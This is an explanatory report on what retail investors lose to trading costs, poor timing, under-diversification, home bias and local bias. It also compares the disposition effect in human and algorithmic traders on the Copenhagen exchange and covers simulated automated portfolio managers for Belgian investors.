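Robinhood and many other American brokers no longer charge a commission on shares. Without commissions, which took 1.7%, a round trip in the 1990s would have cost 1%, and the average household's trading costs would have been 0.75 points a year instead of 2.0. The difference between buying and selling prices has also narrowed since then for large companies' shares. Most of the trading costs behind the 6.5-point gap have gone, at least for investors who do not respond by trading more.

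Cheap trading does not improve what people buy. An investor can sell only the shares she owns, but she can buy any of thousands, too many to study. She is therefore likely to buy one that has caught her eye, perhaps because it is in the news or at the top of a list on her phone. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns*, found that Robinhood's customers did more of this attention-driven buying than other retail investors.

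Part of their evidence comes from Robinhood outages, when its customers could not trade but everyone else could. Trading fell most in the shares that were attracting the most attention, which implies that Robinhood's customers had been responsible for an unusually large part of the trading in those shares. The app attracted relatively inexperienced investors, who might have behaved this way anywhere, but the researchers concluded that its features were also partly responsible.

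Shares tended to fall after these customers bought them heavily. The shares they bought most each day had an average abnormal return of −4.7% over 20 days, according to an abstract of the study on the website Evidence Investor. An abnormal return is the part of a return that general market movements do not explain. UC Davis reports a 9% fall after the most extreme episodes, and says that short-sellers, who profit when a price drops, bet against the same shares.

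Suppose Ruth puts $1,000 a month into whichever share is most popular on the app that day. If each purchase trails by 4.7%, she loses $47 a month, or $564 a year, which is 1.1% of her $50,000 account, even though she pays no commission. The estimate applies only to the most heavily bought shares, so a Robinhood customer who avoids those shares or buys an index fund has no reason to expect such a loss.

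Options are still expensive to trade. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, and it usually costs a small fraction of the share's price. If a dealer sells an option at $1.05 and buys it back at $0.95, an investor who buys one and immediately sells it loses 9.5% of her money. On a $100 share, the same ten-cent difference would cost her 0.1%. Options also expire, so an investor who wants to keep a position open has to keep buying new ones. In India's derivatives market, individuals also trade against algorithmic firms, which this report covers with the evidence on rule-based traders.

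### A fund's return and its investors' return

Many people own funds and seldom trade individual shares, but they can still buy and sell the funds at bad times. The usual way to measure the loss is to compare what a fund earned with what its investors earned.

If a fund gains 20% in one year and loses 10% in the next, a dollar invested for both years grows to 1.20 × 0.90, or $1.08, which is a return of 3.9% a year. Funds advertise this figure, the time-weighted return, which does not depend on when anyone invested.

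A client puts in $100 at the start. After the good first year she has $120 and adds another $100. The fund then loses 10% of her $220, which leaves her with $198, so she has lost $2 in a fund that made money. Her dollar-weighted return is the constant yearly rate r at which her deposits would have grown to the same final amount:

100(1 + r)² + 100(1 + r) = 198

The investor's return is about −0.7% a year, 4.6 points below the fund's 3.9%, because she had more money in the fund during the bad year than during the good one.

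*Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026), Morningstar's yearly study of this gap, applied the method to nearly 23,000 American mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on an exchange like shares. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, the funds returned 9.9% a year, while the average dollar in them earned 8.7%. The gap of 1.2 points is about 12% of the funds' return. Morningstar's estimates for the four previous ten-year periods ranged from 1.1 to 1.7 points.

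Journalists and advisers often cite this gap as the return investors lose by buying high and selling low. Ptak warns that the gap doesn't prove individual investors are fallible, because sensible habits can produce it too. Someone who invests part of every pay cheque has the most money in her funds in the later years, so if those years are worse than the earlier ones, her return will be lower than her funds' return even though she made no decision about timing.

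Moves between types of fund also matter. US stock funds had a gap of only 0.4 points, and those holding a broad mix of large companies had none. The average gap across fund types, weighted by the money each held at the start, is roughly 0.8 points. Much of the remaining 0.4 points of the overall gap probably comes from money that moved from one type to another. Over the decade, investors took about $1.6 trillion out of US stock funds, which returned 13.3% a year, and put about $1.5 trillion into taxable bond funds, which returned 3.0%. Some may have panicked, but others were approaching retirement or rebalancing after a long rise in share prices. Rebalancing by an automated manager would widen the gap in the same way.

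The sample includes only funds that existed at the start of 2016, so when an investor moves money from an old fund to a nearly identical new one, the method counts the withdrawal but not the deposit.

### How much of the gap is bad timing?

A more basic objection is that a gap can appear even when timing costs nothing. Riley (2026), in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?*, considers a case where fund returns are random. An investor who chased past returns would still tend to show a gap, even though her wealth would depend only on future returns, which nobody could predict.

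The earlier example can show why. Suppose the fund is equally likely to gain 20% or lose 10% each year, whatever happened the year before. The client invests $100 at the start and adds another $100 only if the fund gains in the first year.

| First year | Second year | Fund's return a year | Client's return a year | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | +20% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| +20% | −10% | 3.9% | −0.7% | −4.6 |
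| −10% | +20% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0 |
| −10% | −10% | −10.0% | −10.0% | 0 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so on average she trails the fund by 1.1 points a year. Yet waiting for a good year before adding her second $100 did not lower its expected gain. It had an even chance of gaining $20 or losing $10, for an expected gain of $5, the same as in any other year. The gap appears because she adds money only after good years, which makes those years count for less in her return than in the fund's. If she had added money only after bad years, she would have beaten the fund by an average of 1.3 points a year, with no more skill.

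Hayley's *Measuring Investors' Historical Returns* (2012) explains that the gap combines two relations. One is between investors' cash flows and later returns, which is timing. The other is between their cash flows and earlier returns, which cannot affect the money they are now investing. A later version of the paper, *Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns* (2014), calls the second a hindsight effect and derives a way to correct for it. For mainstream American shares, Hayley found that the hindsight effect explained the low dollar-weighted returns and that bad timing had very little impact.

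*Aggregation and Dollar-Weighted Returns Issues* (2015) disputes this explanation and attributes the differences mainly to the relative size of investors' balances at the beginning and end of the period. If investors have far more invested at the end, their result depends mostly on the last few years, and the gap depends on whether those years were good. The paper also confirms earlier evidence that the gap for the American market varies considerably with the period chosen. Under either explanation, the gap is not a direct measure of investor error.

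In *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) similarly isolated the cost of poor timing in the Morningstar study itself. Using the sample from the study's 2025 edition, which also reported a gap of 1.2 points, they estimated this cost at only 0.10 points a year. On a $50,000 account, the annual loss falls from $600 to $50, which is less than half of an automated adviser's usual fee.

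The hindsight effect may also explain why Morningstar consistently finds wider gaps in more volatile funds. In the latest study the gap was 0.4 points for the least volatile fifth of funds and 2.1 for the most volatile. Ptak suggests that big swings tempt investors into badly timed trades, which is plausible. But if the fund in the example either gained 40% or lost 30% each year, its average return would still be 5%, and the client's average gap would grow from 1.1 points to 2.5.

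Riley acknowledges that an average of 0.10 points can hide large losses in particular funds. The clearest recent case is the ETFs that hold bitcoin. From their launch in January 2024 to the end of June 2026, they returned 8.5% a year, while the average dollar in them lost about 5.8% a year. Investors put in the most money after bitcoin had risen steeply, then withdrew money as the price fell. Part of that gap must be the hindsight effect, since money followed past gains, but investors still lost money.

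Results were more mixed for ETFs that aim to multiply the daily return of a single company's shares, usually by two. Over the three years to the end of 2025, the average dollar in a fund that follows the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lost more than 38% a year, although the fund itself gained 47.6% a year. In a fund that follows Google's parent company, the average dollar earned nearly 24 percentage points a year more than the fund. Across ten such funds, investors earned about one percentage point a year less than the underlying shares returned, despite taking considerably more risk.

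Investors in buffer ETFs, which use derivatives to keep returns within a set range over a fixed period, earned higher returns than the funds themselves. Most of their money arrived in the month when a new period began, so they behaved more like buy-and-hold investors. They were also lucky that many of them bought in July 2022, just after the worst of that year's fall in shares and bonds.

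## What do home bias and under-diversification cost?

An investor who never trades can still lose out because of what she owns. If Ruth kept her shares in four American companies for twenty years, she would be taking more risk than she needs to for the return she can expect. Her statements would not show this cost, so researchers have to estimate how much return she gives up.

### Why realised returns cannot show the cost

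Comparing the returns of concentrated and diversified portfolios is an unreliable way to measure what under-diversification costs, because a portfolio of four companies can do very well by luck. If Ruth's chipmaker doubles again, her account may beat the index fund, but holding so much of one company will still have been a bad idea.

A longer record improves an estimate of expected return only slowly. The standard error of an average yearly return, which measures how far the average may lie from the true expected return, is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007), in *Down or Out*, calculated this for shares owned by Swedish households. The median share had a volatility of 55% a year and about eight years of data, which gives a standard error of 19 percentage points. A share with a true expected return of 10% could easily have averaged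 −9% or 29% over that period. Even a portfolio with a volatility of 25% would need about 280 years of returns to bring the margin of error (two standard errors) down to three percentage points.

Researchers need a much shorter record to estimate volatility, and how closely two investments move together, than to estimate expected returns. So they measure risk from the data and infer expected returns from a model. Calvet and colleagues used the capital asset pricing model, in which investors earn a reward only for the risk that a security shares with the whole market. A security's beta measures that shared risk. A share with a beta of 0.9 tends to move by 0.9% when the market moves by 1%. If investors expect the market to earn 6% a year above the risk-free rate, they should expect this share to earn 0.9 × 6%, or 5.4%, above that rate.

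The model doesn't account for skill, because it assumes that two portfolios with the same beta have the same expected return no matter who picked them. If some investors do know more than the market, the model overstates what they lose.

### The return loss

Suppose an investor can buy a benchmark fund with a Sharpe ratio (expected return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of S_B. Putting half her money in the fund and half in cash halves both the excess return and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same. Any mix of the fund and cash therefore has an expected excess return of S_B times its volatility.

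Now take an investor who holds other risky assets. They make up a share w of her portfolio, and they have a volatility of σ and an expected excess return of μ. Her whole portfolio has a volatility of wσ and an expected excess return of wμ. A mix of the benchmark and cash with the same volatility would earn S_B × wσ, so her return loss (RL) is the difference:

RL = w × (S_B × σ − μ)

If she is fully invested, with an expected excess return of 7% and volatility of 25%, and the benchmark's Sharpe ratio is 0.4, the loss is 1 × (0.4 × 25 − 7), or 3 percentage points a year. On $50,000 that is $1,500. If she kept half of the money in cash, the loss would be 1.5 points.

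An investor can gain from diversifying without borrowing. If the benchmark fund has a volatility of 20%, she would have to borrow 25 cents for every dollar of her own to reach 25%, which few savers would do. But she could instead put seven eighths of her money in the fund and the rest in cash, and expect the same 7% with a volatility of 17.5% instead of 25%. Calvet and colleagues also checked that their results did not depend on whether households could borrow.

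### Small losses for most Swedish households and large ones for a few

Sweden used to tax wealth, so the government had records of the shares, funds and bank accounts that each household held outside its pension. Calvet and colleagues studied what a random sample of 100,000 households held at the end of 2002. Of these households, 62% owned shares or risky funds.

A typical risky portfolio among these households had a volatility of 19.5% and a beta of 0.89. About 55% of its variance was idiosyncratic risk, which earns no extra return. With an assumed market premium of 6.7% a year, its expected excess return was about 6.0%. The benchmark, a world share index with a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, would have earned 8.8% at the same volatility, so the household lost almost three percentage points a year on its risky assets. The loss on the whole portfolio was smaller because these households kept an average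 of 40% in cash.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Sharpe ratio | Median return loss, in points a year | Loss that 5% of households exceeded | Loss that 1% exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World index, protected against currency movements | 0.45 | 1.17 | 5.04 | 9.86 |
| World index, unprotected | 0.35 | 0.30 | 2.65 | 5.84 |
| Swedish index | 0.27 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 3.28 |

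The first benchmark is efficient if the pricing model is right, but ordinary savers can hardly buy it. The second is a fairer guide to what a household could have gained by changing its portfolio. The median household did slightly better than the Swedish index because the popular funds that Swedish banks sold held many foreign securities. Foreign shares made up 54% of the assets in the most widely held fund.

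The median risky portfolio was worth only about $4,300, so the median household lost $131 a year against the first benchmark and $33 against the second. The average loss against the first benchmark was $740, because a small minority lost a great deal. The 1% with the largest losses lost about $7,500 a year or more.

These households mostly held a few individual shares. Almost half of Swedes with direct shareholdings owned shares in Ericsson, the telecommunications company. The most popular shares had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the ten most popular funds. Wealthier and better educated households held more efficient portfolios, but they also put more money at risk, and on balance their return losses were larger.

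The choice of pricing model affects the estimated loss less than the choice of benchmark does. Calvet and colleagues got similar results with a model that also accounts for company size and valuation. The assumed reward of 6.7% has a larger effect than the pricing model because the loss is proportional to it. With a reward of 4%, the median loss would fall from 1.17 points to 0.7.

The figures also leave out fund fees. By a rough calculation, fees add about 0.3 points to the median loss, as much as the whole median loss against the unprotected world index. A household might have gained as much by switching to cheaper funds as by improving its diversification.

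Results for Dutch households are similar. Gaudecker calculated the return loss from survey data and found that it was half a percentage point or less for four fifths of households and averaged 1.8 points for the rest.

Holding no risky assets costs more than diversifying badly. Calvet and colleagues estimated that the 38% of Swedish households that held none lost 4.3 percentage points a year, if they would otherwise have invested efficiently. But these households resembled those that invested poorly, and assuming they would have invested the same way, the estimated cost fell to 2.3 points.

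Bhamra and Uppal (2019), in *Does Household Finance Matter?*, conclude that small losses to individual households add up to large costs for society. They start from the Swedish estimate of about 1% a year and add the effect of poor diversification on other choices, such as how much to put into risky assets.

### What brokerage records miss

In *Equity Portfolio Diversification*, Goetzmann and Kumar (2008) found that individual investors in the United States held under-diversified portfolios, especially those who were young, less educated or on low incomes. Small account sizes and trading costs explained little of this. The least diversified investors also tended to chase trends, favour local companies and behave like overconfident investors.

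Kumar and Goetzmann reported in a working paper, *Diversification Decisions of Individual Investors and Asset Prices*, that the least diversified group earned 2.4 percentage points a year less than the most diversified, after adjusting for risk. Luck may have affected this gap, since it is based on realised returns. The gap probably also includes losses from other habits, such as overtrading, so adding it to the cost of overtrading would count some losses twice.

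Another weakness of brokerage records is that they show only one account. Suppose an investor has $5,000 with a broker, all in one share with a volatility of 55%, and $45,000 in a workplace pension that holds the benchmark fund from the earlier example. The share's correlation with the fund is 0.4. Someone who saw only the brokerage account would calculate a return loss of 13.2 points, or $660 a year. Across all her savings, the loss is about 0.25 points, or $124 a year.

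*The Aggregate Cost of Equity Underdiversification* reports that studies going back to 1975 have repeatedly found that retail investors own shares in only a few companies. These counts leave out funds, so they can make investors look less diversified than they are. In Sweden, 76% of households that owned shares directly also owned funds, and Calvet and colleagues consider the concentration of a share portfolio meaningless without a complete picture of the household's other holdings.

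Even the Swedish records left out the 16% of households' financial wealth held in pension accounts. Pension money usually goes into funds, so including it would probably have made households look better diversified.

### What investors would have to believe to stay at home

Home bias is one form of under-diversification. In *Investor Diversification and International Equity Markets*, French and Poterba (1991) showed how extreme it was by asking what returns investors would have to expect for their portfolios to make sense. They did not estimate what investors lost.

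The method assumes that an investor has chosen the best portfolio given her beliefs. The return she expects from each market must then equal her risk aversion multiplied by that market's covariance with her portfolio, which measures how much the market adds to her risk. Someone who holds mostly domestic shares gets most of her risk from them, so she must expect a high return from them.

Take an investor with 94% of her shares at home and 6% abroad. Both markets have a volatility of 15%, the correlation between them is 0.5, and her risk aversion is 3, the value French and Poterba used:

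Home: 3 × 0.15² × (0.94 + 0.5 × 0.06) = 6.5%

Abroad: 3 × 0.15² × (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.06) = 3.6%

To justify her home bias, an investor must expect her own market to earn about three percentage points a year more than the foreign one. An investor in the other country with the same bias must expect the opposite, so at least one of them is wrong.

French and Poterba did this for the world's six largest share markets, using estimates of what investors held at the end of 1989. The table also gives a common measure of home bias, calculated here from their figures. It is 0 for an investor who holds foreign shares in proportion to their market value and 1 for an investor who holds none.

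| | American investors | Japanese investors | British investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic part of their share portfolio | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| Domestic market's part of the six markets | 48% | 27% | 14% |
| Home bias | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Real return they must expect at home | 5.5% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Excess over what a market-weighted portfolio implies, in points | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Taxes, trading costs and legal limits on foreign holdings did not seem large enough to explain these portfolios, so French and Poterba attributed them to investors' choices. An American investor needed to overestimate the return on American shares by only 0.9 percentage points to choose such a portfolio. She could hardly have learned of this error from past returns, because even with 60 years of data the standard error of the average American return was two percentage points.

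It is less clear that investors held such beliefs. French and Poterba cite a survey from early 1990 in which Japanese portfolio managers expected 10.8% from Japanese shares over the next year and 12.6% from American ones. They were more optimistic about Japan than American managers were, but to justify holding 98% of a portfolio in Japanese shares, they would have to expect more from Japan than from the United States. Another explanation is that people see unfamiliar investments as riskier than their past volatility suggests.

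The optimism that investors need to justify their home bias is also much larger than the return they lose. Suppose both markets in the example really have an expected excess return of 5%. An even split between them would have a volatility of 13.0%, compared with 14.6% for the portfolio with 94% at home. The split's Sharpe ratio is 0.385, so at the investor's volatility it would earn an excess return of 0.385 × 14.6, or 5.6%. She therefore loses 0.6 points a year. If the correlation between the markets were 0.8 instead of 0.5, she would lose only 0.2 points. A fall in home bias, like the one researchers have seen among clients of automated managers, is therefore worth less when markets are more closely correlated.

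Home bias has probably weakened since 1989. French and Poterba already saw foreign holdings growing, and savers can now buy a world index in a single fund. But in 2002, Swedes still directly held $27.5 billion of shares in Swedish companies and only $2.3 billion in foreign ones. They made most of their foreign investments through funds.

### Do investors know more about local companies?

Many investors also favour companies near where they live. *Individual Investors and Local Bias* (2011), a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that the typical American household has about 30% of its share portfolio in companies with headquarters within 250 miles, although only 12% of companies are that close. The return loss measure assumes this is a mistake, but it might not be if people learn useful things about local companies, for instance from neighbours who work there.

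In *Local does as local is* (2005), Ivkovic and Weisbenner tested whether households use local knowledge when they invest, with records from a large American discount broker for 1991 to 1996. The average household's local holdings earned 3.2 percentage points a year more than its other holdings (3.7 in their 2003 working paper). The gap was wider for companies outside the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Fewer analysts follow smaller companies, so local knowledge should be worth more there, and Ivkovic and Weisbenner concluded that households were using it.

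Seasholes and Zhu (2010), in *Individual Investors and Local Bias*, studied the same broker's customers over the same years and found no advantage to local investing. They combined all households' local holdings into one portfolio, tracked its return over time, and found that its alpha, or average abnormal return, was zero. When they applied the same method to trades, the local shares investors bought did significantly worse than the local shares they sold. This was also true of companies that outsiders know little about.

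Luck affects the two methods differently. If 1,000 households own shares in a nearby chipmaker that beats the market by 20 points one year for reasons nobody foresaw, an average across households contains 1,000 successful local picks. If the researcher treats those picks as independent, the average can look like strong evidence of local knowledge. In the combined portfolio, the same event is one good year for one share, and the variation in the portfolio's returns over time shows how easily chance could have produced the gain.

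Seasholes and Zhu have the better argument, mainly because of the evidence on trades. An investor who learns something valuable about a local company has to buy or sell to profit from it, so an information advantage should show up most clearly in trades. Seasholes and Zhu also use the relevant benchmark. Ivkovic and Weisbenner compared local holdings with the same household's other holdings, which may be too easy a test, because a person who picks local shares less badly than distant ones would still do better with an index fund.

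Even if local shares really did earn 3.2 points more a year, the average household would gain little. In a later article, *Investing in What You Know* (2015), Seasholes and Zhu estimate that individuals hold 14% more of their money in local shares than they would in a neutral portfolio. Moving 14% of a portfolio into local shares would then raise its return by about 0.45 points a year, before allowing for the extra risk.

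A few people may still be well informed. Ivkovic, Sialm and Weisbenner (2008), in *Portfolio Concentration and the Performance of Individual Investors*, point out that someone who can identify shares with high expected returns has a good reason to hold only a few. Goetzmann and Kumar found that under-diversification was costly to most investors, but that a small group seemed to diversify little because they had better information. Professionals may have an advantage too, since Joshua Coval and Tobias Moskowitz found that mutual fund managers had one in their local trades. But overconfidence would make an ordinary investor feel just as well informed.

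Local shares can also add to a household's risk even if their alpha is zero. French and Poterba note that most households own a home near where they work, so their wages and the value of their house already depend on the same local economy. If Ruth works in Ohio, she could lose her job in a regional slump that also lowers the price of her house and of her shares in two of her four companies. In principle, investors could choose shares that do well when their own industry does badly. Calvet and colleagues cite a study of Swedish shareholders by Massimo Massa and Andrei Simonov, who found no sign of this except among the richest.

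## Do rule-based traders avoid the biases, and do they earn more?

A trading algorithm follows a rule written in advance, so it might avoid the biases of people who decide trade by trade. Researchers can check this directly for the disposition effect, because some exchanges record which accounts belong to algorithms. It is harder to find out whether algorithms also earn more, and the answer depends heavily on what researchers compare them with.

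### Algorithms and people on one exchange

Liaudinskas's *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading* uses records of trades from 146 algorithmic and 1,151 human accounts on the Copenhagen stock exchange in 2016 and 2017. The exchange issues separate accounts for algorithms, so Liaudinskas could identify them without guessing from trading speed. Most of the traders worked for large international banks, so the humans in the comparison were professionals, not retail investors.

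Liaudinskas measured the disposition effect as the proportion of gains realised (PGR) minus the proportion of losses realised (PLR), counting euros where Odean had counted stocks. Suppose that by 5 pm a trader's winning positions have gained €1,000, of which she has realised €220, and her losing positions have lost €1,000, of which she has realised €140. Her PGR is 22%, her PLR is 14%, and her disposition effect is 8 percentage points. The calculation restarts each morning as if every trader held no shares, so it measures how traders treat the positions they opened that day.

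A raw comparison would be misleading because the average algorithm made 1,603 trades a day and the average person 172. Someone who trades a few times a month realises almost no gains or losses on a typical day. Liaudinskas therefore matched algorithms with people in two ways. The first kept only traders that traded for their own firm and whose average time between trades was within 5% of that of a trader in the other group. The second matched them day by day on five characteristics, including turnover and portfolio size.

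| | Gains realised by 5 pm | Losses realised by 5 pm | Disposition effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All algorithms (146) | 31% | 30% | 1.3 (not significant) |
| All people (1,151) | 14% | 10% | 4.5 |
| Algorithms matched on trading frequency (52) | 32% | 30% | 2.0 (not significant) |
| People matched on trading frequency (126) | 22% | 14% | 8.9 |
| Algorithms matched day by day (59) | 36% | 34% | 2.7 (not significant) |
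| People matched day by day (116) | 36% | 24% | 11.7 |

In the most closely matched comparison, people and programs realised gains at the same rate, but people were much slower to realise losses.

Liaudinskas also found that two explanations Odean had considered did not account for the gap. The higher cost of trading fallen shares would not affect short positions, in which a trader sells borrowed shares, but people showed the same effect there. Rebalancing did not explain the gap, since people still showed an effect of 6.3 points when Liaudinskas counted only positions they had closed completely at some point in the day.

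### The cold-morning test

People and programs differ in more than their feelings, so a gap between them does not prove a psychological cause. To get closer to the cause, Liaudinskas used the temperature between 8 and 9 am in the city where each trader worked, which could affect the trader's mood or concentration but would reveal nothing about Danish companies. Psychologists have linked mild weather to better mood and clearer thinking. A morning counted as warm if its temperature was at or above the city's median for the surrounding month.

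By 10 am, after an hour of trading, people had an average disposition effect of 7.0 points on warm mornings and 8.5 on cold ones. The algorithms trading in the same market showed no significant difference between warm and cold mornings. They serve as a control group, because their trades should also have shifted if cold weather had affected share prices in a way that made selling winners sensible. Among people, the difference was clear in spring and autumn, weak in summer and winter, and gone by 10:45.

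Liaudinskas set out three possible links between temperature and the disposition effect. In two of them, warmth would reduce the effect by improving mood or thinking, and in the third it would increase the effect by making traders overconfident. The theory could therefore have explained a result in either direction. Liaudinskas also tested seven other weather variables, such as sunshine and rain, and none had a robust effect. With eight variables, chance alone can easily make one look important. The simplest version of the temperature result is strong enough to withstand that objection, since it would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 tries. The result is weaker, at about one in 90, after allowing for differences between individual traders and trading days.

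The test supports the view that psychology contributes to the human effect, but it does not measure how much. People still had an effect of 7.0 points on warm mornings, and the test does not separate the part that comes from feelings from the part that comes from mistaken beliefs about prices.

### The same pattern as an error and as a strategy

The average disposition effect across all algorithms is close to zero partly because opposite patterns cancel out. Of the 146 algorithms, 25 (17%) had a clear disposition effect, and 18 had a clear reverse effect, realising losses faster than gains. In *Human vs. Machine*, an earlier version of the study, Liaudinskas (2022) found the disposition effect in 11 of the 22 fastest algorithms.

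The 25 programs seem to have been contrarian traders, which buy after a price falls and sell after it rises, to profit when prices swing back. Suppose such a program buys 100 shares at €50 and another 100 when the price drops to €49. If the price recovers to €50, it sells all 200 and makes €100. If the price drops to €48 instead, it buys more. It realises gains and adds to losing positions, so its PGR will be high and its PLR low. A program that bets on trends continuing does the reverse.

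A contrarian trader sells winners and also buys more of its losers, while someone who merely dislikes realising a loss has no particular reason to buy more. To tell the two apart, Liaudinskas tested how well the tendencies to sell winners and to add to losers each predicted a trader's disposition effect on a given day. Among people with a disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners counted about four times as much as the tendency to add to losers. Among the 25 programs, the two counted about equally, as contrarian trading would imply. With only 25 programs, the test could miss a real difference, so it does not prove that contrarian trading explains the programs' whole disposition effect.

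Algorithms with a disposition effect earned about €1,300 a day on average, and the others earned about €900. People with a disposition effect lost about €700 a day, while the others lost about €90, a loss that could have been due to chance.

The same pattern of sales can therefore be an error in one trader and a strategy in another. PGR minus PLR does not distinguish the two, because it does not measure whether the losers a trader keeps later recover. Odean had to follow share prices for a year to find that out. A trading program that an investor buys may produce the same pattern. One of Robinhood's own examples, an agent that buys shares after a sharp fall and sells them when they recover, would produce a disposition effect by design, whether or not the rule makes money.

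*When Machines Beat Bias*, Liaudinskas's summary on the blog of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, reports that the average result holds for several types of algorithm, including market-making programs. It also warns that these programs mainly followed fixed rules. The people who wrote the rules had time to think them through and did not have to decide while watching a loss grow. Programs that learn from data could pick up biases from it, which is one reason not to extend the finding to language models that trade.

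### Committing to a sale in advance

Individuals can automate part of their selling without a trading program. A stop-loss order sells a share once its price falls to a level the investor has chosen, and a take-gain order does the same when the price rises to a chosen level. *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2017) reports an experiment in which binding orders reduced the disposition effect but reminders did not.

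The 72 participants, students at the University of Konstanz in Germany, traded six artificial assets over 31 rounds. In each round an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, which participants had to infer from its price. Keeping losers was a mistake in this game because an asset that had fallen a lot was more likely to have a low chance of rising. An asset with a 40% chance of rising lost an average of 0.6% a round, while one with a 60% chance gained 1.6%.

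One group could only buy and sell by hand. A second group could also trade by hand, but had to set a lower and an upper price limit for each asset they bought, and the computer sold the whole holding when the price reached either limit. A third group had to set the same kinds of limits, but the computer only notified them when the price reached one. Both of these groups could set limits so extreme that they would never apply.

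Participants could trade in every round, so anyone who always carried out their plans would have done equally well without the automatic sales. Yet the group with automatic sales had a significantly smaller disposition effect, because its members realised more of their losses. They realised gains at about the same rate as the others. The disposition effect was as large in the group that received reminders as in the group without any limits.

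Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that participants held on to losing assets mainly because they lacked self-control. People planned to sell at a loss but backed out when the loss arrived, and automatic orders helped because they took effect without a second decision. Participants' beliefs about prices are a less likely explanation, because being able to commit to a sale should not change how anyone expects an asset to perform. Participants who still expected the price to rise could also have bought the asset back at once for the same price, but they did not.

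The finding about reminders is less secure. People in the first two groups took part in the same sessions and were randomly assigned to have automatic sales or not, but the reminder group had a separate session. With 72 people divided among three groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from reminders.

Outside the laboratory, stop-loss orders seem to go with a smaller disposition effect and take-gain orders with a larger one. Fischbacher and colleagues cite a study of British investors for the first finding and Linnainmaa's Finnish records for the second. The second is to be expected, since take-gain orders sell only winners. Investors choose these orders themselves, so the differences may partly reflect who uses them. Liaudinskas notes that such orders accounted for only about 20% of closed positions on one currency-trading platform. Automatic selling can help people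 who know they will hesitate to sell, provided they set it up.

Selling losers was the right choice on average in Konstanz, but a stop-loss order will lower returns where prices tend to bounce back.

### Professional managers against a random rule

The simplest selling rule is to pick a holding at random. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2023) compared this rule with the decisions of professionals who ran 783 portfolios for institutions such as pension funds. The portfolios averaged $573 million, and the managers made 4.4 million trades between 2000 and 2016.

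Suppose a manager sells her shares in one company, while the random rule would have sold another of her holdings that she did not trade that day. If the shares she sold return 10% over the next year and the others return 9.2%, her choice has cost her 0.8 percentage points. On average, the managers' sales did worse than random selling by about that much, or 80 basis points a year.

The managers' purchases earned over 100 basis points a year more than a rule that bought more of a randomly chosen holding. Replacing the managers with a random rule for both buying and selling would probably have lowered returns, while replacing them only for selling would have raised returns.

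Akepanidtaworn and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. In interviews, managers described selling mainly as a way to raise money for the next purchase. They were more than 50% more likely to sell their best and worst performers than holdings that had done slightly better or worse than the rest, which resembles the V-shaped pattern Ben-David and Hirshleifer found among retail investors. A manager's sales trailed random selling by almost 180 basis points a year in the periods when that manager was most inclined to sell such extremes, but did not trail it in the periods when the same manager was least inclined to do so.

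The managers could sell well when something drew their attention to their holdings. On days when companies reported earnings, the managers' sales did more than 150 basis points a year better than on other days, and beat the random rule. A program that made managers review every holding before a sale might therefore work as well as one that sold for them, though the study tested neither.

### Shadow portfolios for Belgian investors

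In *Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos*, D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues (2020) simulated how an automated manager would have run the accounts of retail investors who did not have one. The data came from an online broker in Belgium and covered January 2003 to March 2012. Their 2019 working paper describes the method and results for 20,622 investors. The average portfolio was worth about €28,000 and the median €7,552, and the median investor held three stocks.

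Each investor got an "alter ego", a simulated portfolio that changed its holdings once a quarter and could hold only cash and the shares and ETFs she had owned in the past two years. This restriction makes the comparison fairer, because the alter ego could not outperform her simply by picking companies she had never heard of. It also means that the alter ego could do little to reduce home bias.

The simplest alter ego divided the money equally among all the permitted securities. The others balanced expected return against risk. With a single share, the program would choose the fraction w of the portfolio to invest so as to maximise

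wμ − ½w²σ²

where μ is the share's expected return and σ its volatility. The best choice is w = μ/σ². For a share with an expected return of 5% and a volatility of 25%, that is 0.05/0.0625, so the program invests 80% and keeps 20% in cash. If the expected return is negative, it holds only cash, because the rules did not let it bet on a fall. With several shares the program also takes into account how they move together.

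The result then depends on the estimate of μ. One version used the average return over the previous two years. Another used machine learning to search past prices and economic data, such as interest rates, for patterns that predict returns.

| Rule | Median gap between alter ego and investor, in points a year | A quarter of investors did better than their alter ego by at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in each security | −0.5 | 13.7 points |
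| Past two years' average returns | 0.6 | 12.7 points |
| Machine-learning forecasts | 3.4 | 10.2 points |

The equal-weight rule in the first row ignores purchase prices and past returns, so it has no disposition effect and does not chase trends. Yet it earned slightly less than the median investor before trading costs, so taking feelings out of the decision did not by itself improve the return. The rule trades only once a quarter, so its greatest advantage over a person who trades often would be in trading costs, which these figures leave out.

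The machine-learning version did better. On the median portfolio, 3.4 points would be worth about €250 a year. Almost all of that advantage came from one episode, as the median yearly returns show:

| | Investors | Machine-learning alter egos |
|---|---|---|
| Before the financial crisis | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| During the crisis (December 2007 to June 2009) | −29.0% | 0.0% |
| After the crisis | 5.6% | 2.1% |

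During the crisis the program forecast negative returns for more than half of all the shares, so the median alter ego went into cash. In the good years before and after, its caution reduced returns by several percentage points a year. Because the record includes only one crash, it cannot show whether the program would detect the next one or stay in cash through a boom.

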